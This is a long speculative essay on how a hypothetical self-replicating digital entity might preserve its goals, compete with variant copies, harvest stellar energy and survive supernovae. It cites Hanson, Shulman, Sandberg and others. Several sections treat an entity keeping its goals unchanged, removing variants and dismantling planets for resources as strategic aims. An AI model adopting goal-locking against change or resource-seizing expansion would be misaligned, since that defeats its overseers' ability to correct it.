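A digital entity could make random errors in its stored goals much rarer by keeping redundant copies. Suppose it keeps five copies of every bit, regularly compares them by majority vote, and rewrites any copy that disagrees. Each copy has an independent probability p of flipping between one vote and the next. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five have flipped. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, and any given three all flip with probability p³, so if p is small, the error rate is about 10p³ per bit at each vote.

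Take p to be one in 100 billion per day, and let the program and memory fill a petabyte, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. With one vote a day, the results over a billion years are:

| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong result, per bit per day | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10⁻¹¹ | Each bit flips 3 or 4 times on average, so nothing is left |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | About 900,000 |
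| 5 | 10⁻³² | 0.00003 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Five copies therefore give about a 1 in 30,000 chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years, but only if the entity checks them often. If it voted once a year, it should expect about four wrong bits over the same period. A probe that switched itself off for a 500-year flight and didn't vote until it arrived would average about half a wrong bit per trip, and probably more, because radiation between the stars would raise p.

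But if a single fault, such as a bug in the program that runs the vote, changed all five copies in the same way once every billion days, this would happen about 365 times in a billion years, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Errors in an entity's program would therefore come mainly from shared faults. The entity could reduce these errors by using several checking programs with different designs, though it would have to make sure that the designs didn't share a mistake.

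Error correction also works best if the goals are in a separate file. In today's neural networks, whatever goals a system has are spread through the same numbers that hold its knowledge, and these numbers change when it learns. Freezing them all would protect the goals but stop the learning. An entity built like this could store a tested early version of itself, and occasionally restart from it or ask it to judge important decisions. After a million years of new science, though, the early version might have difficulty understanding those decisions.

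Even a perfectly preserved goal can become ambiguous. An entity told to protect its makers would have to decide what that meant if some of them had merged with machines and the rest had evolved into several species. Two copies with exactly the same stored goal could reach different answers.

### Errors in the machinery

A physical replicator also has to copy its hardware. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that hardware errors could build up until the probes stopped working, even if their software stayed correct.

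He takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. They sometimes make mistakes, so a faulty ribosome may build even faultier ones. In a simple model, suppose perfect machinery makes 1% of its parts defective, and each percentage point of defects in the machinery adds b percentage points to the next generation's defects. If b is 0.5, defects settle at 2%. If b is 1.2, they reach 26% after ten generations and keep rising. The threshold is b = 1, and biologists call what happens above it an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay below the threshold.

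In Kowald's model of what this would do to probes, each generation works 5% less well than the last, and so takes longer to build the next. Replication stops once performance falls below 10% of the original. The stars are 5 light-years apart, each flight takes 500 years, and the first replication also takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. They never get past 225 light-years, because performance falls below the limit in the 45th generation.

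The distance depends heavily on the 5%. If each generation lost 0.1%, the lineage would last about 2,300 generations and could travel 11,500 light-years. With a loss of 0.01%, it could travel 115,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Galaxy. Any constant loss eventually leads to failure, but constant loss isn't inevitable, as the cells show.

Kowald accepts that someone could build a probe that never deteriorates, but argues that nobody would want to. High accuracy means rejecting more parts and carrying more testing equipment, which slows replication. He guesses from long-lived animals that intelligent species live for 100 to 200 years, or perhaps 1,000 if they abolish ageing. They would therefore prefer quick results from nearby stars to results from distant stars that they would never see, and would choose an accuracy below the threshold needed to prevent deterioration.

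This is a reasonable account of what short-lived builders might fund, but it is much less convincing for a digital entity that expects to be around when the distant results come in. Such an entity could also make copying more accurate. The probe can measure every new part against the design in its error-corrected memory, instead of against its own worn part, and discard any part outside the permitted range. It can take its unit of length from the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits, which is the same at every star. The measuring instruments would have to be good enough to build their own replacements, so the threshold remains, but many designs could be on the safe side of it. If even one civilisation built such a probe, the probe's descendants could keep spreading long after those of other civilisations' probes had broken down.

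The errors Kowald describes would also do little to change a lineage's goals. A probe with worn-out machine tools would still have its ancestors' goals, but it couldn't build another probe.

### Selection among copies

An error rate that is low enough for one entity may be too high for a large population. If each of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars had one entity, and each entity kept five copies of every bit, the expected total over a billion years would be about three million wrong bits. Most would do nothing or cause damage, but a rare error that made its carrier spread faster would multiply. With seven copies of every bit, the expected number of wrong bits in the whole population falls to 0.0001, so the extra storage could be worthwhile.

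Variants can also come from upgrades, bargains with neighbours or different interpretations of the same goal, which error correction does not prevent. The parasites in Tierra evolved in a system that Ray designed to flip bits. A careful entity would have far fewer variants, but even one that replicated better could spread through selection.

Suppose one copy in a million has slightly different goals. It surveys fewer stars, say, and puts the savings into building more probes. If the number of variants relative to the rest starts at x and grows by a fraction s in each generation, the two groups are equal after

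n = ln(1/x) / ln(1 + s)

generations. With x at one in a million and 500 years per generation, this gives:

| Growth in relative share per generation (s) | Generations until half the population | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 72,000 |
| 1% | 1,390 | 700,000 |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 6.9 million |

If a variant started out a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, these times would only double, so an entity can't protect itself just by keeping variants rare. It would need to prevent them altogether, take away their advantage or remove them. If the other copies found and destroyed 2% of the variants in each generation, a variant with a 1% advantage would slowly die out. The copies would have to do this locally, because a warning could take 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy.

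### Hanson's race for cosmic resources

The economist Robin Hanson worked out where this kind of selection would lead. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that whoever reaches a star system first gets to keep it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" to start new colonies. If it launches N seeds, and A must set out for one to survive the trip, it leaves on average

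G = N / A

surviving seeds. Hanson argues that at the very front of the expansion, G must be 1. If it were higher, some colonists could accept slower growth in exchange for more speed, by leaving earlier or travelling further. They would pull ahead without dying out, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until there is no growth left to exchange, so the colonists at the front are the ones who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

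Their colonies would grow enormously and then lose almost everything on the way to the next star, so tougher seeds would be extremely valuable. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survived a trip, a seed that could get twice as far through dust and radiation would have a one-in-a-million chance. Hanson calculates that a million such seeds would be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists would use whatever supported rapid growth and move on quickly. Colonies left behind, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, would also try to catch up instead of building anything that lasted. On this view the makers' goals have very little influence, because an entity that stopped to pursue them would fall behind and its descendants would miss out on the new stars.

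Shulman replies that an entity can race now and pursue its goals later. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that only wants to expand. The first can copy the second's strategy exactly until no unclaimed stars are left within reach, and then use what it has to create happy lives. Until then it only has to carry the instructions for doing so, which he estimates might take up a billionth of a probe's memory and slow its travel by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. This delay would matter eventually if the race could go on for ever, but the expansion of the universe permanently limits how many galaxies can be reached.

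Selection acts on what entities do, so it can hardly distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. A variant with a selective advantage of one trillionth per generation would need about 14 trillion generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. At 500 years per generation, that would take half a million times the present age of the universe.

The reply works only if an entity can put its real goal aside for billions of years, keep it intact, and recognise when the race is over. If it stops too early it loses territory, and if its neighbours are still armed it may have to keep devoting resources to defence. The goal must also be one that can wait. An entity that wanted to protect its makers' home planet could hardly use the planet for fuel first and protect it later. Shulman's argument is therefore convincing for unlimited goals that can be postponed, while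 Hanson's is more likely to apply to goals that need resources early on.

### One entity or many competitors

Hanson's model also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper on how to settle the universe quickly, contrasts his short hops from star to star, which allow time for selection, with very long-distance settlement, which takes only a few generations. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post about a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe could copy itself on arrival and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. This takes about two generations, and a variant with a 1% advantage would go from 1 in a million to 1.02 in a million in that time. Crossing our own Galaxy in 5-light-year hops takes about 20,000 generations, which is more than enough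 for the same variant to take over.

Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. If copies inspect one another and agree on which upgrades to accept, they can stop a competitive variant while it is still rare. Entities built by different makers would find it harder to coordinate because they would have no common original to compare themselves with. Even if each preserved its own goals perfectly, they would still compete once they met.

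We can therefore reasonably model a digital entity as one agent with one goal if all its copies descend from one well-tested original, check themselves often, and either spread in few generations or police each other. A population of competitors is the better model if the copies spread in short hops, upgrade themselves separately, or meet entities with other makers. The same expansion can also start as the first and become the second. Under the assumptions of the 1% example, variants would make up less than 0.02% of the population after 250,000 years, but almost all of it after a million.

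## How it would obtain and spend energy

A digital entity needs energy to run its computers, whether it races for new stars or stays at home. Physics sets a minimum for part of that energy, and the minimum depends on temperature, so the entity has to decide how cold to run its computers as well as where to find fuel.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. Imagine a bit as a single gas particle in a box, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the particle in the left half wherever it started, which it can do by pushing a piston in from the right. The particle keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. If the box stays at temperature T, all of that work comes out as heat. The pressure of one particle in a volume V is kT/V, where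 k is Boltzmann's constant, and adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

E = kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an entity that captured all of it and ran at this limit could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second.

A colder machine could erase more bits with the same energy, but it would have more trouble getting rid of its heat. In space it can only radiate heat away, and a black shell of radius r at temperature T radiates

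P = 4πr²σT⁴

where σ is a constant of nature. If P is the Sun's whole output, the shell has a radius of about 1.7 astronomical units at 300 K (one astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). At 30 K the radius is about 170 AU. The table assumes that the shell weighs one kilogram per square metre:

| Temperature | Erasures per second | Radius | Mass in Earths | Time for light to cross |
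|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 AU | 0.14 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 15 AU | 11 | 4 hours |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 AU | 1,400 | 2 days |

A shell at 30 K would do ten times the computation of one at 300 K, but it would need ten thousand times the area and weigh about three times as much as all the Sun's planets together. An entity that could reach ten stars would do better to build ten shells at 300 K, which would give the same increase in computation for only ten times the material. The cold shell would also compute slowly if each step depended on results from the far side.

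### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that destroy information. A circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 destroys information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If the circuit also keeps its inputs, it can run backwards, and the limit no longer applies.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes how to make any computation reversible. The machine stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backward until its working memory is blank again. In principle, it uses energy only to prepare the input and write the answer.

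Error correction uses energy because it erases information. After a machine corrects a bit, nothing in that bit shows that it was ever wrong. The machine can delay this energy use by moving the error into spare memory, but it must erase that memory before using it again.

Speed also affects how much energy a computation uses. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that driving a reversible computer forward at a finite rate causes a kind of friction, and that the energy lost to it per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But if errors occur at a constant rate, more of them occur during a slower step. Suppose that at full speed each step loses 1 unit of energy to friction and uses 0.0001 units to correct errors. At a hundredth of the speed, each figure is 0.01, so a step uses 0.02 units in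 total, about a fiftieth of the energy it used at full speed. Slowing down further would increase the energy used per step.

The figure of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ per second is therefore an upper limit on bit erasures, and a machine that erased one bit per million steps could compute a million times faster than one that erased a bit at every step. No one knows how close a real machine could get to this.

Protecting a stored goal from errors takes very little energy by this standard. The petabyte stored in five copies in the earlier example would accumulate about 400,000 errors a day. Even if each repair took 100 erasures, the minimum energy needed at 300 K would be about a ten-trillionth of a joule a day.

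### Dyson swarms

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with energy collectors. No known material could bear the stresses in a solid shell around a star, so most writers now imagine a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors in orbit.

Such a swarm would need upkeep to survive. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates that a collector on a random orbit would typically have its first collision after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance would destroy itself within about a year. Each collision throws out fragments fast enough to destroy more collectors, in a cascade that could take only days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a full swarm on random orbits would self-destruct immediately if left alone.

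A sensible builder would use orderly orbits, such as nested circular belts, each tilted slightly more than the one inside it. Planets could still gradually pull the belts until their orbits cross. Lacki estimates that Jupiter would destroy an untended swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun in a few hundred thousand years. Much of the damage comes from the Lidov–Kozai effect, in which a planet's gravity turns steeply tilted circular orbits into long thin ones. Orbits tilted by less than about 39 degrees escape this effect, though weaker disturbances would eventually affect them too. A swarm limited to these orbits could still cover 63% of the sky as seen from the star.

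Maintaining the collectors seems feasible for an entity that is still active. If a collector weighs a tonne per square metre, reflected sunlight can change its speed by about 0.14 kilometres a second in a thousand years. Correcting a typical small distortion of its orbit takes a change of about 0.3 kilometres a second, or roughly two thousand years of sunlight, while Jupiter's gravity would take tens of thousands of years to cause serious problems. The collectors could therefore steer without fuel. Lacki also imagines self-replicating machines that rebuild broken collectors from the fragments, but wonders whether they might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fall apart. An entity that relied on these machines would have to prevent goal drift in them as well as in itself.

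The entity could also remove the planets. According to Lacki's figures, a few days of the Sun's output would be enough to take apart a planet like the Earth, and decades of it to eject Jupiter. Or the entity could choose a star with no companions.

A star exerts no net pull on a uniform rigid shell around it, so nothing keeps the shell centred and it can drift into the star. McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found that under certain conditions a rigid ring or shell can stay in place without steering if it encloses the smaller of two bodies orbiting each other. The stresses on the structure would remain a problem. This solution also favours paired bodies, whereas a swarm does better around a single star.

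Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes the engineer Robert Bradbury's proposed Matrioshka brain as several Dyson spheres nested like the Russian dolls it is named after, each computing with the waste heat of the one inside it. Nesting uses energy that a single hot shell would waste, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between temperature and area. The outermost shell still has to radiate the star's entire output, so its temperature limits how many bits the whole structure can erase.

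### More energy from the same mass

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star converts only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, give about 1% for stellar fusion, which is roughly right for the hydrogen that fuses into helium (the exact figure is 0.7%). The figure for the whole star is lower because a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it becomes a red giant.

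An entity could therefore get more by removing the star's gas and using it elsewhere. The last column shows how long one solar mass would last at the Sun's present power:

| Source | Share of mass released | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Light from a Sun-like star | 0.07% | 10 billion years |
| Fusing all of the star's hydrogen into helium | 0.5% | 74 billion years |
| Gas spiralling into a black hole that doesn't spin | 5.7% | 840 billion years |
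| Gas spiralling into a black hole with the greatest possible spin | 42% | 6 trillion years |

The black-hole figures come from general relativity. Gas circling a black hole loses energy through friction and radiates it as it sinks inwards, until it reaches the last stable orbit and falls in. A spinning black hole allows stable orbits much closer in, so the gas radiates more energy before it falls.

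Lifting a kilogram of hydrogen from the Sun's surface into space takes only about 0.03% of the energy the hydrogen would release by fusing. Even if the Sun's whole output went into lifting, it would remove slightly less than the Moon's mass each year, so dismantling the Sun would take tens of millions of years.

Fusing the hydrogen is harder. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that even at the Sun's centre a cubic metre produces less than 300 watts, and nobody knows how to build a compact reactor for it. The simplest solution might be to make small stars. Red dwarfs with less than about a third of the Sun's mass keep their gas well mixed, so they eventually fuse nearly all their hydrogen without help.

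The philosopher Clément Vidal suggests that some civilisations may already feed on stars. Centauri Dreams describes these "stellivores" as drawing gas from a small companion star, in some cases onto a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star. Gas falling onto a neutron star releases roughly 15 to 20% of its mass as energy. A commenter on the article argues that a Dyson sphere would be a huge step backwards from this.

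Vidal imagines an intelligence living on a neutron star, where its fuel yields about 300 times as much energy per kilogram as starlight does. But the temperature there may be around a million kelvin, and erasing a bit at that temperature takes over 3,000 times as much energy as at 300 K. Such an entity would get fewer erasures from each kilogram than one with an ordinary Dyson swarm, unless it sent the energy somewhere cooler or rarely erased anything.

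### Cold regions and small stars

Ćirković and Bradbury start from Dick's Intelligence Principle and assume that advanced civilisations want to process information efficiently. They expect such civilisations to move towards the edge of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their machines, but not so far out that matter is too scarce. Far from the Galaxy's centre, the temperature of an unpowered object falls in inverse proportion to the square root of its distance from the centre, so the number of bits a machine can erase per joule grows as the square root of that distance.

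The reasoning is sound, but the gain seems small. By Ćirković and Bradbury's own figures, starlight near the Sun has less than twice the energy density of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. This would put a black object between the stars at about 3.5 K, compared with 2.7 K in the emptiest parts of space. Moving there would therefore improve efficiency by at most about 30%. An entity that runs on a whole star would gain even less, because its own waste heat would keep its computers much hotter than their surroundings in either place.

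Another reason to move, according to Ćirković and Bradbury, is that the outer Galaxy has more hydrogen that stars haven't yet fused. They picture the migrants as compact and slow-moving, more like city-states than empires.

The kind of star makes a bigger difference. If an entity has a fixed radiating area, its temperature rises as the fourth root of its power, P, so the number of bits it can erase with a fixed store of energy is proportional to P^(−1/4). Using the energy 10,000 times more slowly lets it erase ten times as many bits. An entity powered by a red dwarf would have to use energy slowly. A red dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's power could keep a shell with a radius of 1.7 AU at about 53 K, where each joule would erase 5.6 times as many bits as at 300 K. A red dwarf with a fifth of the Sun's mass can also release at least as much energy over its life as the Sun will, but over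 a trillion years or more.

The planetary scientist Kevin Hand argues in *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015) that a thinking machine able to repair itself has no need to reproduce, and that one star system should eventually provide enough for any calculation. He expects it to move once, to a stable red dwarf, and perhaps never travel again. Lacki's results support this choice in one respect, since red dwarfs are more likely than heavier stars to have no companion star. But a swarm close enough to a red dwarf to receive as much light as the Earth does would complete an orbit in a few days, and if its guidance failed, a cascade of collisions could destroy it in minutes.

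### Waiting for a colder universe

Instead of moving somewhere colder, an entity could wait for the universe to cool. The expansion of the universe is cooling the background radiation, and the Landauer limit falls with it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that old civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they lie dormant through a hot summer. These civilisations would gather matter, shut down almost everything, and start computing when the universe is cold.

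If expansion continues as cosmologists expect, the background temperature will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K after roughly 1.4 trillion years. Since it is about 3 K today, a joule saved until then could erase some 10³⁰ times as many bits. If the Earth's mass were converted entirely into energy and used then, it could erase more bits than all the matter in the observable universe could today. Dormant entities could let the stars burn in the meantime, because stars lose so little of their mass as light.

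Sandberg and colleagues admit that the full gain would be hard to use. At 10⁻³⁰ K, even a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. They suggest it might be rational to start computing at about 10⁻⁸ K, after 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of memory errors. The gain would then be a factor of about 300 million.

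Bennett and colleagues dispute this argument, replying that the essential resource for erasure is negentropy, the amount by which a system is less disordered than it could be. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The energy needed depends on the background temperature only if the heat has to go into the background.

An ideal engine running between a litre of water at 87 °C and another at 7 °C can power the erasure of about 7 × 10²⁴ bits before both litres reach 47 °C. The disorder from the erased bits goes into the cooler litre. The number of bits doesn't depend on the temperature of deep space, so waiting a trillion years for space to cool wouldn't increase it. The present universe is full of hot and cold things that an entity could use in this way.

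Waiting would start to pay only after the entity had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to one temperature. Suppose it then has a store at 3 K, and the background gradually cools to 0.003 K. For a store with constant heat capacity C, the number of bits it can erase by waiting until the end is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (x − 1 − ln x)

where x is the starting temperature of the store divided by the final temperature of the background. Here x is 1,000, so the bracket comes to about 992. If the entity used each tiny temperature difference as soon as it appeared, it would get almost nothing. So a gain from waiting does exist, but at the end of a very long period of activity. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the entity could put off the wait by using spare matter to enclose some of the background radiation and treating that as another store. This gives it a reason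 to collect even lukewarm, inert matter.

The rebuttal seems decisive against the claim that an entity should sleep now. It assumes ideal engines and computers, though, and Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether the late gain would remain in a more realistic model of the expanding universe. An ordinary Dyson swarm also falls short of their ideal, because it radiates its waste heat into space and can't recover it. But the star shines whether or not anyone collects its light, so an entity loses very little by computing with starlight now and saving its matter for later.

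### Whether it could think for ever

Dyson asked in 1979 whether life could have infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy. This is mathematically possible if the universe keeps cooling without limit. Suppose each era is half as warm as the last, so that the same number of thoughts takes half the energy. If the first era uses one unit of energy, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2 units, while the number of thoughts grows forever. Dyson also proposed hibernating for longer and longer periods so that the waste heat could escape.

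The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticised this plan in 2000. One of their objections, as Sandberg and colleagues recount it, was that in the kind of universe Dyson considered, a system would receive only a finite number of photons from the background and eventually lose thermal contact with it. The accelerating expansion of the universe, discovered in the late 1990s, removes that difficulty but creates a worse one, because the temperature cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Every erasure therefore uses at least about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. An entity that turned the whole mass of the Sun into energy could perform only about 7 × 10⁹⁹ erasures.

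Reversible computing wouldn't make the plan work, because errors keep appearing and correcting them uses up the stored energy. Even without errors, a memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a machine with a finite memory must eventually repeat itself. An entity that wanted to think new thoughts forever would therefore fail under known physics, but the limit is so remote that it would hardly affect what the entity did in its first trillion years.

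### Goals that call for haste, patience or little energy

Delay makes some goals harder to achieve. An entity that wants to visit as many galaxies as possible should spend much of its energy at the start, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries more of them out of reach every year. The same applies if it has to beat a rival to a resource or save something that will soon perish.

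Some entities would care about how much they compute but not when, such as one that wants to know as many digits of pi as possible. Such an entity should be patient and run cold and slowly. It might not find this tedious, because a mind that runs at a thousandth of its former speed also experiences a thousandth of the time. Both sides of the aestivation dispute agree that it should still gather matter early, before anyone else does.

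Waiting for the universe to cool also requires the entity to keep its energy store extremely secure. Even on Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković's figures, a 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years amounts to growth of only about one part in 20 billion a year. If the entity discounts the future at a higher rate than that, it should not wait. The same is true if its yearly risk of losing the store exceeds that rate. With a one-in-a-billion chance each year that a rival took everything, the chance of still having the store at the end would be about 10⁻⁶⁰⁸, far too small for a 10³⁰-fold gain to offset. Sandberg and colleagues answer that redundant copies and automatic guards could keep the risk extremely low, but the entity would have to be confident of that before it went dormant.

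Many goals need little energy. Making 32 paperclips takes very little, and so does the error correction that keeps an archive or a stored personality intact. Hand's solitary machine would need more, but perhaps not more than one star. His claim that a single system is enough for any calculation is false for an unlimited goal such as calculating pi, but nearly true for problems whose difficulty doubles with each extra bit. If checking one combination requires erasing one bit at 300 K, the Sun's lifetime output is enough to check every combination of about 215 bits, and 100 billion such stars would extend this to about 251 bits. An entity interested mainly in problems of this kind would gain very little from taking over the Galaxy.

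## How it would survive supernovae and other hazards

An entity that plans to use its energy over billions of years has to survive natural hazards, some of which could strike a whole planetary system at once. Researchers have studied supernovae, which are exploding stars, more closely than most of these hazards. In a core-collapse supernova, a star with more than about eight times the Sun's mass runs out of fuel and its core collapses. In a type Ia supernova, a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a smaller star, explodes.

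### What arrives, and when

The table gives rough figures for a core-collapse supernova 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years) away, which is about eight times the distance from the Sun to the nearest star.

| What arrives | When, counting from the first light | Energy released (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | A few hours earlier | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Visible light | The first months | 10⁴² |
| Gamma rays | Mostly the first two years | 10⁴⁰ |
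| Cosmic rays | Decades to tens of thousands of years later | 10⁴³ |
| Debris | Thousands of years later | 10⁴⁴ |

Neutrinos carry almost all the energy of a core-collapse supernova. They escape from the core at once, while the shock takes hours to reach the star's surface and light it up. They pass through almost anything, so a computer 10 parsecs away would absorb less than a millionth of a gray from them (one gray is one joule of absorbed radiation per kilogram). The visible light would deliver about as much energy in total as ten minutes of ordinary sunlight.

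Gamma rays come from radioactive metals made in the explosion, and can't escape until the debris thins. *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae* (Gehrels, Laird and colleagues, 2003) relies on a model in which the gamma rays peak after about 340 days. Some supernovae also run into dense gas that the star shed earlier. *X-ray-luminous Supernovae* (Brunton, O'Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) collects observations of 31 such supernovae and reports strong X-rays months to years after the explosion.

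Cosmic rays are charged particles, mostly protons, that the blast wave accelerates. Magnetic fields between the stars bend their paths, so they arrive later than the light and over a long time. Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, calculated that the rays' effect on an atmosphere 50 parsecs away would peak about 1,000 years after the light. At 20 parsecs, the effect was strongest at 100 years, the earliest time they modelled.

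Ten solar masses of supernova debris, spread over a sphere with a radius of 10 parsecs, come to only about 17 milligrams per square metre. Geologists have found debris on Earth in the form of radioactive iron-60 from supernovae about 3 million and 7 to 8 million years ago. *Distances to Recent Near-Earth Supernovae From Geological and Lunar 60Fe* (2023) argues that the more recent supernova must have been more than 20 parsecs away, because there was no major mass extinction at the time.

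### The dose to a computer

Gamma rays travel in straight lines, so the energy E spreads over a sphere, and each square metre at distance d receives

F = E / (4πd²)

If a supernova ten parsecs (3.09 × 10¹⁷ metres) away emitted 10⁴⁰ joules of gamma rays, about 8.4 kilojoules would reach each square metre. At typical gamma-ray energies, silicon absorbs about 0.0028 joules per kilogram for each joule per square metre, so an unshielded chip would receive about 23 gray. "Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae", by Gehrels and colleagues, uses 1.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules, which would raise the dose to about 42 gray.

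Sinclair and Dyer, in *Radiation Effects and COTS Parts in SmallSats*, give tolerances for satellite parts. Google engineers tested one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam, and Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, report that its memory began to show irregularities at 20 gray. The other tests still ran correctly at 150 gray, the highest dose they tried. The last column below shows how close a supernova would have to be for its gamma rays to deliver each dose to an unshielded chip:

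| Part | Dose it can take (gray) | Distance (parsecs) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest commercial parts | Under 10 | 15 or more |
| Memory of Google's AI chip | 20 | 11 |
| Most commercial parts | 50 | 7 |
| Radiation-hardened parts | 1,000 to over 10,000 | 1.5 to under 0.5 |

Gamma rays from a supernova endanger ordinary electronics within roughly 10 parsecs, but hardened electronics only if the star is very close.

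Cosmic rays are worse, because they carry about a thousand times as much energy and keep arriving for centuries. They now deliver roughly 0.1 gray a year to lightly shielded silicon in deep space. Thomas and Yelland found that a supernova would raise the ionisation they cause in the atmosphere to about 200 times normal at 20 parsecs and 1,000 times at 10 parsecs. If the dose in space rose by the same factors, an ordinary part that tolerates 50 gray would last two and a half years at 20 parsecs and six months at 10, where hardened parts would last ten years or more. Gehrels and colleagues assumed only a hundredfold increase at 10 parsecs, which would make the lifetimes at that distance ten times longer.

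Particles can also corrupt a calculation without destroying the chip. Google's processor made about one undetected error for every 0.17 gray of protons when running typical AI programs. At 100 gray a year, each chip would make between one and two such errors a day, so an entity would have to check its calculations as well as its stored memory.

### Why a biosphere is vulnerable in a different way

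An atmosphere stops gamma rays before they reach the ground, but on the way down they break up nitrogen molecules, as cosmic rays do, and the nitrogen forms nitric oxide. A molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone and gives it up to another oxygen atom, and it can repeat this several hundred times before something else removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light from the planet's own sun reaches the surface, and this causes most of the harm.

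Gehrels and colleagues set the danger level at a 47% loss of ozone, which roughly doubles the ultraviolet light harmful to life. They calculated that a supernova would have to be within about 8 parsecs to cause it. Thomas and Yelland assumed more energy in cosmic rays and calculated a 62% loss at 20 parsecs, so they raised the danger distance to 20. They allow that it could be anywhere from 4 to 160 parsecs, mainly because nobody can predict how magnetic fields will deflect the particles. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024) gives a similar distance, 18 parsecs, based on the direct effect of radiation on organisms, and Brunton and colleagues estimate that the X-rays alone could be lethal out to about 50 parsecs.

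Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues disagree in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*. In their more detailed model, the atmosphere lost only about 10% of its ozone when they increased cosmic rays a hundredfold, because some of the reactions also make ozone or tie up the nitric oxide. Thomas and Yelland got a 17% loss from about a tenfold increase in ionisation, so the dispute is as much about the chemistry as about the supernova. Twenty parsecs is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be too high.

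Dangerously close supernovae are rare. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) counted the massive stars within 1,000 parsecs of the Sun and estimated about 2.5 core-collapse supernovae per billion years within 20 parsecs, the distance it took as the limit of danger. The expected number scales with the cube of the distance, so there would be about 0.3 per billion years within 10 parsecs. The older rate used by Gehrels and colleagues would give about nine times as many.

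An unshielded computer 20 parsecs from a supernova would do no better than a biosphere. But its owner could see the flash decades before the worst of the radiation arrived and use that time to move underground. Forests can't be moved underground, although a biosphere can recover without any plan. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) treats a mass extinction as a delay of about 10 million years, which is short compared with the life of a star like the Sun.

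### Digging in, moving away or shrinking the star

A machine could probably survive most supernovae by burying itself. The Earth's atmosphere weighs about 10 tonnes per square metre, the same as four metres of rock. Thomas and Yelland list the yearly dose at sea level from muons, the penetrating particles that cosmic rays produce in the air. For a supernova at 20 parsecs, their figures add up to a little under 30 gray over 10,000 years, which most commercial parts could tolerate. Four metres of rock should give about the same protection. One metre would cut the gamma rays by a factor of thousands.

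Mass matters more on a spacecraft, and the best shielding material depends on the type of radiation. Sinclair and Dyer point out that aluminium stops protons and electrons better than the same mass of tungsten, while heavy metals are generally better against gamma rays. A ship would probably be best shielded with both.

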